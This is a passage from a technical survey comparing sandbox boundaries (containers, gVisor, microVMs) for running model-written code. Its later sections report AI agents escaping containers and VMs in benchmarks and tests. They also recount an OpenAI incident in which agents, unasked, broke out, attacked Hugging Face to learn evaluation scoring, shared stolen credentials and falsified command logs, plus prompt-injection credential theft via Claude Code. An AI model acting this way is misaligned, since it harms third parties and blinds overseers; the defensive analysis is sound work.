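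Operators can't easily fix these defaults. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked at seven common protections, including seccomp, AppArmor, user namespaces and a limit on the number of processes. Adding five of them to Daytona would require changes to its source code. gVisor would need source changes only for AppArmor, and the three microVM products would need none. Most of these findings come from reading source code, so an operator should test whether a product still works after adding a protection.

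### Probes that reach the guest's kernel

The feature and device probes ran inside the sandbox, and a feature counted as reached if a kernel handled the request. That kernel was the host's in Daytona, normally the Sentry in gVisor, and the guest's in the three microVMs, which all reported kernel versions different from the host's. Only Daytona's figure therefore directly describes the host.

E2B's score of 7 and microsandbox's score of 11 probably depend on which features each guest kernel includes and whether the program runs as root. Those differences affect how easily code can take over the guest, but they don't measure the host's exposure. Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute E2B's score to Firecracker's seccomp filter and microsandbox's score to its lack of one. This explanation doesn't work, because the filter applies to the monitor process on the host. When a program in the guest requests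 io_uring, the guest kernel handles the request, which doesn't reach the monitor's filter.

The device probe has the same problem. It sent ten common ioctl commands to device files in each sandbox, and all three microVMs recognised the same nine. The device files in a guest belong to the guest kernel's drivers, and Firecracker emulates its few devices instead of passing the host's through, so this result doesn't support Andronchik and Lokhmakov's conclusion that a hostile guest can reach the host's device drivers. Linux guests would probably also recognise the same common commands whatever virtual machine monitor they used.

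Tracing the monitor's system calls on the host while the probe runs in the guest could settle the question. If the monitor passed the commands to host drivers, matching ioctl calls would appear in the trace. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report no such test, and their traces cover only the two ordinary tasks.

A program in Arrakis could open /dev/kvm, and three harmless commands returned real values, including a limit of six virtual processors. The commands most likely went to KVM in the guest kernel. The result still matters for the host, because KVM works in a guest only if the host offers nested virtualization.

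Arrakis also runs sandboxed code as root by default, so it met both preconditions for Januscape, which became public two months later. The tests predate the Januscape fix, so the test host was probably vulnerable. Andronchik and Lokhmakov were right to single out Arrakis, although the danger comes from nested virtualization rather than direct access to the host's /dev/kvm.

### How far products lag behind fixes

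Developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc usually publish an advisory and a fixed version on the same day, so the delay from advisory to fix is usually zero, however long the fix took to write. Operators remain exposed until the sandbox product they use includes the fixed version, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found large differences between products in how long that takes.

Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, while Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 newer releases. It lacked two important fixes. One, available for about 90 days, closed a leak of host data through disk images. The other, available for a week, corrected a use-after-free in the virtual disk code that could allow a full escape.

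Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that self-hosted E2B had kept a build of Firecracker 1.14.1 for 399 days, since April 2025. Either the date or the version number must be wrong. AWS disclosed the jailer vulnerability on 23 January 2026 and listed 1.14.1 as a fixed version. If Firecracker's fixes come out on the day of the advisory, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov found, version 1.14.1 was only about four months old when they checked.

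The error also casts doubt on the claim that E2B had gone at least 44 days without the fix for Firecracker's PCI bug. The build contains the bug if the version number is right, but an attacker can use it only where the operator has turned PCI on. If the date is right, the build may be older than 1.13.0, the first version AWS lists as affected. Customers of E2B's hosted service can't check, because the company doesn't publish which version it runs.

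The other products were more up to date. Daytona's standard installation uses Docker's own packages, which included fixes for the runc vulnerabilities of November 2025, and Microsandbox updated libkrun every one to three months. Products with stronger isolation weren't always more up to date. Daytona had the weakest isolation of the five but received the runc fixes, while Arrakis ran microVMs on an old virtual machine monitor.

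gVisor's developers fix vulnerabilities first and announce them later. For four recent ones, a fixed release came out between 165 and 458 days before the public record. Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider this strictly better for operators than simultaneous disclosure. That is true for operators who always install the latest release. Operators who stay on an old version get no warning in the meantime, while attackers can study the fix in the public source code, as SiCk claims to have done with Dirty Frag.

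These findings describe the products in May 2026, and some may have updated their engines since.

### Why no published vulnerabilities can be a bad sign

Libkrun had no published vulnerabilities. This could be because its code has no serious bugs, because nobody has looked hard for them, or because developers fixed them without an announcement. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the second explanation is most likely. They found no academic security study of libkrun and no sign that its developers use *fuzzing*, an automated search that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. They therefore treat libkrun as unmeasured and leave it out of the ranking.

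Only gVisor and the Linux kernel had continuous fuzzing with public results. Firecracker had no public fuzzer, although Amazon may well run one privately. Cloud Hypervisor had 18 fuzzing programs, including one for its virtual disk, but its automated checks compiled them without running them. An outside researcher reviewing the disk code by hand found the use-after-free that Arrakis had yet to fix. Running the fuzzing programs might have revealed it sooner.

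Counts above zero are also hard to compare. Andronchik and Lokhmakov classify both of Firecracker's 2026 vulnerabilities as escapes, but the attacker in the jailer bug is a user already on the host. They also say both bugs were in parts of the kernel that Firecracker's filter still allows, but the bugs were in Firecracker's own code, and changing the filter would not have removed them.

The engine counts also exclude the host kernel, which had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same two years, compared with 11 across all five engines. Most of the 3,500 don't help a sandboxed program escape. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume that a guest can exploit a host kernel bug only if the monitor has a bug too, but Januscape and PwnEscape later disproved this.

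### Host-kernel code executed, as measured in 2020

System calls are only the entry points to the kernel. An older study, *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020), measured how much of the code behind them ran. It tested calculation, networking, memory use and file writing for ten minutes each, and recorded which of the host kernel's about 806,000 lines of source code ran at least once.

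| Environment | System calls allowed in 2020 | Host-kernel lines executed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | No filter | 63,163 |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 |
| runc container | All except 44 | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 53, or 68 with the host's networking | 91,161 |

gVisor looks much more restricted than runc when measured by system calls, but slightly worse when measured by lines of host code executed. Firecracker had the shortest list of allowed calls, yet it ran more host code than an ordinary process with no isolation.

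The rankings differ because the amount of code behind a system call varies greatly. The monitor runs a virtual processor with one ioctl command, so a trace shows only one kind of call. Firecracker's calculation test ran about 6,000 lines of code in KVM's main directory behind that call. KVM also handles some VM exits without returning to the monitor, so a system call trace doesn't show that work.

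gVisor makes fewer kinds of call than a container does, but the host kernel often runs the same code to answer them. When a program asks for memory, the Sentry obtains it from the host in blocks of 16 MB. In the memory test, the kernel's mapping function ran more than a million times for runc and 5,382 times for gVisor. The line count treats these as equal, because it records only whether a line ran. Anjali and colleagues also ran gVisor in a mode that uses KVM to intercept system calls, which added host code that its other modes avoid.

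A microVM moves some network processing out of the host. In the network test, Firecracker used about 12,400 lines of the host's network code, compared with about 20,400 for runc. The host still had to forward the guest's packets, and PwnEscape attacked that stage.

The exact figures are out of date. By 2026, the filters for Firecracker and gVisor each allowed about 50% more calls, although the two studies may not have counted them the same way.

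Both methods record what harmless programs do, so neither finds all the code an attacker could use. Nothing in the 2020 tests required the cryptographic sockets involved in Copy Fail, so runc's total probably omits that code, although a default container could reach it. Firecracker's total probably also omits the nested-virtualization code involved in Januscape. Anjali and colleagues acknowledge that simple benchmarks give only a hint about security and suggest that stronger claims may require measuring all the kernel code a platform can reach.

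## What AI models have done against containers and virtual machines

In 2026, researchers tested whether a language model could find a bug in reachable kernel code and use it to escape, which can't be determined by counting that code. They tested containers first and then a virtual machine. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents also got out of an evaluation environment and attacked another company, though nobody had told them to.

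### Eighteen weakened containers

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether models can break out of containers. The team came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and published its first results in March 2026.

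Each of the 18 tasks puts a model in a container with a known weakness that the researchers added. Four tasks concern orchestration software such as Kubernetes, eight concern the container runtime and its settings, and six concern the kernel. The model gets a command line, usually as root, and has to read a text file outside the container. It is told to escape but not which weakness is present. A run succeeds only if the model submits the exact text of the file.

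The container runs inside a virtual machine, which stands in for the host. A model that escapes the container reaches only that virtual machine, so the computer underneath stays protected. The benchmark doesn't test whether models can also escape the virtual machine.

A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and two others who rated them independently largely agreed. Each model tried each task five times, with a budget per try of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The table shows the March 2026 results for the two strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

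| Difficulty | Tasks | Examples | Successful runs, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Privileged mode, Docker socket, writable host mount | Nearly all |
| 3 | 7 | The runc bugs of 2019 and 2024, older kernel bugs | 40% each |
| 4–5 | 5 | Complex kernel bugs, multi-step attacks on Kubernetes | None |

The entry for the easiest tasks follows from the overall success rates, which were 50% for GPT-5 and 49% for Opus 4.5. The easiest tasks mostly involve settings that remove a container's boundary, and each would take a professional less than half an hour. No model succeeded at levels 4 or 5, but each had only 25 runs there, and a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts could easily fail all 25.

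Smaller models did much worse overall. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of runs and OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27%, although it is newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have reduced its skill. But its score also partly reflects how often it gave up, since it stopped before using its budget in 92% of its failed runs and wrote some form of refusal in nearly half of all its runs.

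### More tokens and newer models

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. This holds for the tasks as a group, but not necessarily for any single vulnerability. Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford many attempts or one much longer run.

The researchers also ran GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 with a hint that named the weakness. In runs of under 100,000 tokens, the hint helped both models a lot, which suggests that they spent much of their early effort looking for the weakness. With larger budgets, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's.

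A revised version of the paper adds models released within two months of the first version. These models had 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget. In the table, successful runs are the total of 90 minus the failures.

| Model | Successful runs, of 90 | Failed runs in which the sandbox broke |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76 | 14 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 20 of 31 |
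| GPT-5.4 Pro | 60 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 15 of 32 |

The figure for GPT-5.4 Pro is less certain because technical errors at OpenAI ended 11 of its runs. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved every task at least once, including those at levels 4 and 5.

Marchand and colleagues compare this 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than five months earlier. The 56% is probably the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, since it matches 10 of 18. The share of individual runs that succeeded rose from 49% to about 84%. Some of this increase may come from the larger budget rather than the newer model, because both changed at once.

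The sandbox usually broke because the model had run a destructive exploit in it. Marchand and colleagues count these runs as failures, reasoning that a crash would attract attention and end the attack. An operator with other workloads on the host might still consider the crash harmful. In 18 of the 75 crashes the team found among the newer models, the virtual machine standing in for the host stopped responding, which on a real server would have stopped every container.

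All the weaknesses in the benchmark were already public, and the kernel bugs date from 2016 to 2022, so a patched and carefully configured host has none of them. Nobody was monitoring for attacks during the tests. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. Their results support this advice where an operator makes configuration mistakes or patches late, but the benchmark didn't include a well-configured, up-to-date container.

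While developing the benchmark, the researchers also had to close four unintended ways out. Two relied on a different kernel bug from the planned one. In the other two, the model logged in to the virtual machine over the network, once with a default password and once with a key published online. Stronger isolation around the container would not have prevented those logins, because the model could still have reached the login service.

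### GPT-5.6-Cyber against a QEMU virtual machine

In August 2026, Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model to which the company had early access, to break out of a virtual machine on his Linux workstation and read a file on the host (*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, 2026). The virtual machine ran on QEMU and KVM, with an AMD processor and Debian 12, an older but still supported release.

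At first, the host kernel lacked the fix for Januscape, the KVM bug disclosed the month before. The agent wrote its own exploit, and the host froze after about an hour. Dinaburg counts this as an escape because he has no doubt that the agent would have succeeded with more work. But the agent hadn't reached the file, and Kim's public code for Januscape also crashes hosts, so a crash alone adds little to what was already known.

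Dinaburg then installed Debian's latest kernel. This time, the agent escaped through libslirp, a library that QEMU can use to connect a guest to the network. Dinaburg hadn't known that his virtual machine used it. The agent combined two flaws that the library's developers already knew about. One had a CVE number, but Debian 12 still shipped a vulnerable version. The developers had fixed the other without labelling it a vulnerability, so distributions had little reason to release the fix quickly.

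For the last attempt, he built the newest QEMU and libslirp himself and left out the features he didn't need. The agent worked for about 12 hours. It attacked the host's print server, which had a known flaw, but AppArmor stopped it from completing the exploit. It also tried to read the host's memory through processor flaws, but the results were too unreliable to use. It finally escaped with a chain of four bugs. Three were previously unknown, including one in QEMU. The fourth already had a fix, which hadn't reached Debian's kernel because nobody had recognised the bug as a security problem.

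Dinaburg reports that his main job was to restart the computer when the host froze, whereas the PwnEscape researchers directed their model's work themselves.

He tested one computer and gave no success rate. He had turned off the kernel's defences against processor flaws, which many owners of similar machines leave on. He also ran the agent on the host and let it log in to the guest, so that it could continue if an escape attempt crashed the guest. He recognised that the agent could cheat this way, but reasoned that he could check the final exploit for cheating. An agent confined to the guest would probably have known less about the host and might have lost its progress in a crash.

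The trial also provides little evidence about Firecracker, which uses neither libslirp nor QEMU, although host kernel bugs can still affect it. Dinaburg concludes more broadly that an off-the-shelf virtual machine (VM) has too much attack surface to contain such an agent, and that even running the VM with a display adds to the risk (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*).

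That is an argument for smaller monitors, and InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and also calls for faster patching. It credits Firecracker with "some containment" but adds that vulnerabilities remained, which is too general to count as a test result. Leaving out features wasn't enough to protect Dinaburg's minimal QEMU, though that build probably still contained far more code than Firecracker does.

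### The way out to Hugging Face

In OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a given flaw in a given program. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in separate containers without direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran inside its own network.

The table lists the main barriers that gave way, in order.

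| July 2026 | Barrier the agents passed | What let them through |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's block on internet access | A flaw in the package server |
| 9 | The sandbox, as far as its parent virtual machine | OpenAI doesn't give the cause |
| 10 | Hugging Face's login | User credentials exposed online |
| 11 | Hugging Face's dataset servers | Software that processed uploaded files unsafely |
| 11–12 | Hugging Face's clusters | Stolen tokens and a privileged workload |
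| 19 | The container around OpenAI's package server | A public bug in the shared host kernel |

The container boundary failed on 9 July, when two agents independently became root in the virtual machine that surrounded their test sandbox. Other agents had first reached the internet the day before, through the package server. One of the two agents with root tried to connect directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it then used the package server too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also describes agents that got out of their containers.

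OpenAI's account of the attack includes no escape from a virtual machine to the physical host. In Prasakis's terms, the north boundary failed. Putting each agent in a microVM would probably have made it harder to gain root outside the container, but would have left the route to the internet open, because each microVM would still have needed access to the same package server.

A package server makes connections on behalf of the programs it serves. If the server has a flaw in how it handles requests, a program without internet access may be able to make it fetch something other than a package. The small host proxy that can replace a microVM's network card carries the same risk, so it needs a short list of permitted destinations and very few other features.

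OpenAI had already tried to close this route. In late May, agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and on 26 June they used a different one to gain administrator rights. Their activity caused the server to fail on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it, blocked the paths that agents had used and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another flaw. Willison (2026) points out that the release notes for one later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

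The server also connected agents that were supposed to work alone, because each could see anything the others stored there. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, including working credentials. Sandboxes that can write to the same service can communicate, however strong the boundary around each one.

### Credentials and unsafe parsing at Hugging Face

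On 10 July, an agent found 14 valid user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face and shared them with the other agents. Agents then uploaded datasets designed to exploit the software that read them. One upload made a server return its configuration, including passwords and keys. Another made a server run commands hidden in a template expression. The server evaluated the expression without a sandbox, which is much the same mistake as passing model output to `eval`.

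From there, they mostly used permissions the servers already had. One agent used a server's Kubernetes access to enter a privileged workload, which gave it root on the underlying machine. OpenAI mentions no kernel bug in this part of the attack. Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and went from a single container to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

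The agents also took over a container that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. The customer's application accepted requests without a login, and the agents used it to run code and relay traffic. Modal confirmed that its isolation had held, but this didn't help Hugging Face because the agents needed only the container's network connection.

On 19 July, agents escaped from a package server's container through the kernel it shared with the host machine. They noticed that the kernel had a recent public vulnerability, CVE-2026-53362, and adapted the public exploit to become root on the machine. This eventually gave them control of the cluster and access to its secrets. OpenAI says this event played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

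A day later, OpenAI required a microVM for every workload in this research environment. It also initially blocked all outgoing traffic, and later removed the package server. MicroVMs around the agents would not have stopped the kernel exploit, because the container that failed belonged to the package server, not an agent. OpenAI's later plan covers this gap by also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes use, and it adds a second layer of network controls outside the sandbox.

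METR also found that some agents, after leaving the container, replaced part of the system that carried out their commands, so that the record showed one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained these false entries. All the cases METR noticed were small tests, but it can't rule out that it missed better-hidden ones. An operator who relies on logs to detect an escape therefore has to collect them somewhere the sandboxed code can't reach even after it escapes.

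Most of this account comes from OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check the main findings. METR examined what the agents did and why, but not the safeguards or the extent of the damage, and it did not verify OpenAI's report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing, in Anthropic's case during misconfigured evaluations.

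### Escapes under instruction and without it

Marchand and colleagues told their models to escape and assured them they had permission. Dinaburg also made escape the goal. These results therefore measure what models can do when told to attack a boundary. They are relevant to adversarial code, and to steered code if the model follows a planted instruction to escape. They don't show how often a model would try to escape during an ordinary task such as analysing a spreadsheet.

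In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had told the agents to exploit particular programs, but had not asked them to attack its package server or another company. METR found that the agents often described the attack in their written reasoning as outside their task, but joined in anyway. About 700 took part. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. The main purpose was to find out how the evaluation was scored, so that the agents could get credit for tasks they couldn't solve.

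Many of those tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among these. OpenAI had also turned off several safeguards, and most of the activity came from an internal model trained to be unusually persistent. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in its products reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That suggests such behaviour is much rarer in ordinary use, although the figure comes from the company that sells the products.

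Agents have also tried to get around restrictions during tasks unrelated to security. On 8 May, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that referred to files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. It tried to break into the package server to get them, but failed. Another agent had to change the time shown on a post on a local website that offered no way to do this. It discovered that its browser ran as root, used this to give itself root access and changed the time. Training rewarded that result, and OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one training run.

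An operator can address both cases without a stronger boundary, by not running the browser as root and by making sure that an agent can reach the files its task requires. The kernel exploit of 19 July is harder to explain as a configuration problem. The agents escaped that container without being asked to, by adapting a public exploit, which is the same ability that SandboxEscapeBench measures when it instructs models to escape.

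## Which boundary is adequate for which job

An isolation boundary is adequate for a job if likely attackers, whether people or models, can't get past it or would gain little by doing so. In most cases, answering four questions is enough to decide whether a boundary is adequate.

Which boundary is adequate depends partly on who could have influenced the code. If only the developer and the model could, the main danger is a mistake, and almost any boundary that limits files and memory will contain it. If the model has read web pages, bug reports or other people's repositories, the code may carry out a stranger's instructions. If strangers can submit code themselves, or the model can write exploits, the operator has to expect an attack on the boundary.

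The choice of boundary also depends on what else is on the host. Credentials and other people's data matter most, but ordinary configuration can also reveal a lot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told an agent called OpenClaw to explore the environment it ran in. The agent had no outside network access except to language models, but it still worked out the organisation's name, the operator's full name and part of the cloud infrastructure. Domain names in the network settings and certificates contained references to AISI.

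Which boundary is adequate depends partly on who shares the host. An escape on a single-user machine mainly harms that user, but on a shared machine, one customer's code can escape and expose all the other customers, and a crash stops everyone's work.

The choice of boundary depends partly on how quickly the operator installs fixes. Exploits for Copy Fail were public weeks before some distributions had a fixed kernel. An operator who updates container hosts once a month leaves them open to any code that can run a published exploit. MicroVM hosts need fixes too, but a guest can reach fewer of the host kernel's bugs.

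The answer to the last question depends more on the operator than on the job, so the table applies the other three questions to five common jobs.

| Job | Who could have influenced the code | What else is on the host | Who shares it | Least adequate boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | Any user of the application | The application's memory and credentials | All its users | A small parser inside the process |
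| Running unit tests on benchmark solutions | The model | Little, on a dedicated test machine | Other test runs | A hardened container |
| A coding agent on a developer's laptop | Anyone whose text the agent reads | SSH keys, cloud credentials, source code | Only the developer | An operating-system sandbox, or a microVM for unattended work |
| A code interpreter for many customers | Any customer | Other customers' data | All customers | A microVM or gVisor sandbox per session |
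| Testing a model with strong hacking skills | A capable attacker, the model itself | Nothing, if the operator prepares it well | Nobody | A virtual machine on a separate, disposable machine |

### What each boundary costs

The figures below come from different machines and years, so small differences between rows mean little. Wang and Zheng list all the start-up times but describe measurements only for Docker and for Sandlock, their own sandbox. The gVisor speeds come from *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of AI agents deployed in healthcare, and the Firecracker speeds come from Amazon's tests in 2020.

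| Boundary | Start-up | File and network speed | Hardware virtualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | Redis, a database, runs at normal speed | Not needed |
| Docker container | 300 ms | Redis runs at 76% of normal speed | Not needed |
| gVisor | 200 ms | Sequential file reads 20–40% slower, new connections 2–5 ms slower | Not needed |
| Firecracker microVM | 100 ms | Small disk reads at 4% of the hardware's rate, network at a third of the host's | Needed |

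On these figures, a microVM starts faster than a Docker container, so start-up time is a poor reason to prefer the container. If an operator runs 10,000 short programs one after another, each in a new microVM that takes 125 milliseconds to start (the upper limit that Firecracker's developers give), start-up adds about 21 minutes in total. If ten run at once, it adds about 2 minutes.

Loading packages often takes longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three Python libraries. When its image wasn't yet on the host, the container took 17.4 seconds to get ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack one layer. When the libraries were already on disk in compiled form, each took 1 to 2.8 seconds to import. At one second per run, imports would add 2.8 hours to the 10,000 runs, eight times the time spent starting the microVMs.

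A snapshot taken after the import avoids most of this delay, and Sivaraman and colleagues restored such snapshots in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. But nobody can prepare a snapshot for every need, because in 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions they studied, the agent asked for new packages after its first step. They propose keeping a small set of snapshots that together cover most requests. They tested this with containers, so the savings for microVMs may differ.

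If the monitor process uses 5 MiB for each microVM, 1,000 microVMs need about 4.9 GiB before any guest memory. Giving each guest 128 MiB adds another 125 GiB, and giving each 2 GiB adds almost 2 TiB. Guests rarely use their full allowance at once, but the host may run out of memory if the operator promises more than it has.

Slower file access and connections hardly affect an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. In the healthcare deployment, the model took between half a second and three seconds to respond, so a few extra milliseconds per connection made no practical difference. Monitoring can slow programs more than the isolation boundary does. *Isolation Levels*, which documents METR's platform for testing models, describes virtual machines that record every program start. A shell loop in one of them started about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 when programs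 didn't wait for the recording.

A job that needs a GPU sometimes can't run behind the stronger boundaries. Firecracker doesn't emulate a GPU, and none of the hardened sandboxes on METR's platform gives access to one. METR allows exceptions, but the part of the sandbox that uses the GPU then runs in an ordinary container on the host's kernel. Some larger virtual machine monitors, such as QEMU, can give a guest a whole GPU, but this exposes the device itself to the guest.

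### An arithmetic expression

If a user asks for a 12% discount, the model might return `price * 0.88`. Any user can influence that text, so the developer shouldn't pass it to `eval`. A small parser that limits the size of inputs and results is enough to evaluate it.

Running the expression in a microVM would add 100 milliseconds or more to a calculation that takes microseconds, and would add very little protection beyond what the parser already provides. Kernel updates also matter little here, since the expression can't make system calls.

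When model-written code needs files or a Python library, the developer should run it outside the host process instead of adding functions to the parser.

### Unit tests on benchmark solutions

Coding benchmarks score a model by running its solutions against unit tests. The likely problems are endless loops, huge memory requests and stray deletions. A hardened container is enough protection against these if the test machine does nothing else and is easy to replace.

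The evaluation software should stay outside the container, because it holds the keys for calling the model. Inspect, AISI's framework for testing models, runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. Inspect also has a "local" mode that runs the commands alongside the evaluation software, but AISI's *Sandboxes* reserves this mode for evaluations that already run inside another sandbox. METR blocks the mode completely, because the commands would have access to the evaluation's credentials and files. The benchmark's own Python code still runs alongside the evaluation software, so METR's rule doesn't protect against a malicious benchmark.

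Each solution should get a new container with no network, a non-root user, Docker's default seccomp filter, and limits on memory, processes and time. The container shouldn't hold the answers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's models have looked through a project's Git history for the answers to a coding test, and have identified a benchmark so they could decrypt its answer key.

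The operator needs gVisor or a microVM if outsiders can submit solutions, or if the tests are used to train a model, because training can reward the model for probing its environment. An operator who already has microVMs might as well use them from the beginning, since they start at least as quickly as containers.

### A coding agent on a developer's laptop

Running a coding agent on a developer's laptop is the hardest job to judge, because the laptop holds valuable credentials and the developer wants the agent to use its files and tools. Asking for permission before each action provides little protection. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of such requests. It then added an operating-system sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and permission requests fell by 84%. Commands in the sandbox can read files, but they can write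 only to the project and have no network access by default.

Sandboxes of this kind rely on the host's kernel, as containers do, but they suit the most common harm, which is an agent deleting or overwriting something by mistake. A rule about which files a command may change prevents that more directly than a second kernel does. Sandlock can also restrict web requests by address and type, and it can hold back file changes until the developer accepts them. It requires Linux 6.12 or later, but not root privileges or an image.

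Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock's rules with ten checks of permitted and forbidden actions, and all passed. They didn't test it against an attacker. Sandlock isn't designed to protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend microVMs where hostile customers share a machine.

Ease of use also favours lighter sandboxes. Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that 38% were using a sandbox, while 51% had never used one. Current and former users complained most about network connections, having to set up their tools again, and sharing files. The survey was informal and covered Prasakis's contacts, a third of whom work in security, so use among developers generally may be lower. But 60% of those who had never used a sandbox said they had never considered it. For them, a sandbox that is on by default would help more than one that is easier to install.

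An operating-system sandbox is therefore enough for a developer who works alongside the agent and installs updates promptly, but the usual defaults need tightening. The most important change is to stop the agent from reading credentials. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to give Claude Code a prompt telling it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the project and putting the whole development environment in the sandbox, including scripts that start automatically. Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project, so the sandbox has to be in place before the project opens.

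A microVM is the better choice if the agent works unattended, handles unfamiliar repositories, or needs root or Docker. It also suits users who can't judge shell commands. For this reason, Anthropic runs the code from Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user selected.

Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each coding agent its own microVM. Fedora Magazine explains how to start one for a coding agent with Podman, a container tool, and warns that the default memory is too small and that the microVM always starts as root. For software that might be dangerous, it advises using a full or cloud virtual machine. A cloud machine helps because it keeps the code off the user's laptop, but a full virtual machine on the same laptop may not help, since it usually emulates more devices than a microVM.

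Some tools still run outside the microVM. Agents often get extra tools from MCP servers, programs that follow a common protocol. Docker runs local MCP servers on the host and tells users to treat them as trusted. An agent that can run commands through a tool on the host has little need to escape the microVM. The microVM is also likely to hide the agent from a company's security software. Anthropic's business customers found that their software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and the exported logs that Anthropic offers instead don't provide live monitoring.

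### A code interpreter for many customers

Anyone can open an account with a public service, so its operator has to expect attacks that use exploits like the one for Copy Fail. The service therefore needs to put a separate kernel between each customer and the host, using either a microVM or gVisor, and it should never reuse one customer's sandbox for another.

Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs on the company's servers, and Vercel uses Firecracker. gVisor is easier to run on rented machines, while more programs work unchanged in Firecracker. With either, the host should run nothing else, and the operator should be able to install a kernel fix within days. Firecracker also needs its jailer and the other precautions in its production guide.

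Customers' code often needs to use a password-protected service, but the password can stay outside the sandbox. Vercel's firewall can add credentials to requests after they leave the microVM (Lagonsin, 2026, *Vercel launches public bounty to test sandbox escape*). Someone who steals the sandbox's contents then doesn't get the password, although the code can still misuse the service while it runs.

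Kubernetes has a project called Agent Sandbox for managing sandboxes that run model-written code. According to Podala Narasimha, it gives each sandbox a stable identity and can keep a pool of sandboxes already started. A pool of 20 waiting guests with 512 MiB of memory each would reserve 10 GiB. Agent Sandbox doesn't isolate the sandboxes itself, so the operator has to select either gVisor or Kata Containers, which runs containers in small virtual machines. If the operator forgets, Kubernetes uses the cluster's default, which is usually runc. At its strict level, METR's platform prevents this mistake by refusing to start a test if no hardened sandbox is available.

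If all the users work for one company and are allowed to see the same data, a patched and hardened container may be enough. Customers with very sensitive data may need dedicated hosts, since PwnEscape leaked host memory from a carefully configured Firecracker service. Customers who need GPUs may also need dedicated hosts.

### A container inside a microVM

In a design like Vercel's, the container inside the microVM mainly makes software easier to package. It can also add a step for an attacker. Januscape and PwnEscape both required control of the guest, so code running as an ordinary user in the inner container would first have to take over the guest's kernel. The extra step helps only if the operator patches that kernel and doesn't give the agent root outside the container.

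Against adversarial code, an operator should count only the controls that would still work after the code takes over the guest. Anthropic lists six controls for Cowork's virtual machine, but only two are outside the guest's kernel. A second boundary adds little if the same bug can defeat both, as when one container runs inside another on the same kernel. One weak part of a sandbox can also undo the protection of the rest. On METR's platform, a part that uses a GPU runs without the hardened runtime that the other parts keep, so an agent that can run code there can attack the host's kernel.

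Each extra layer adds code, and code written for one product has usually been tested less than widely used software. Anthropic found that gVisor, seccomp and its virtual machines held up, but a network proxy it had written did not. The proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, so hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account there.

### Testing a model with strong hacking skills

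AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) covers restrictions on the model's tools, its access to the host and its access to the network. For high-risk tests, AISI offers virtual machines managed by Proxmox, but the operator should still assume that the model may find a way out of the virtual machine.

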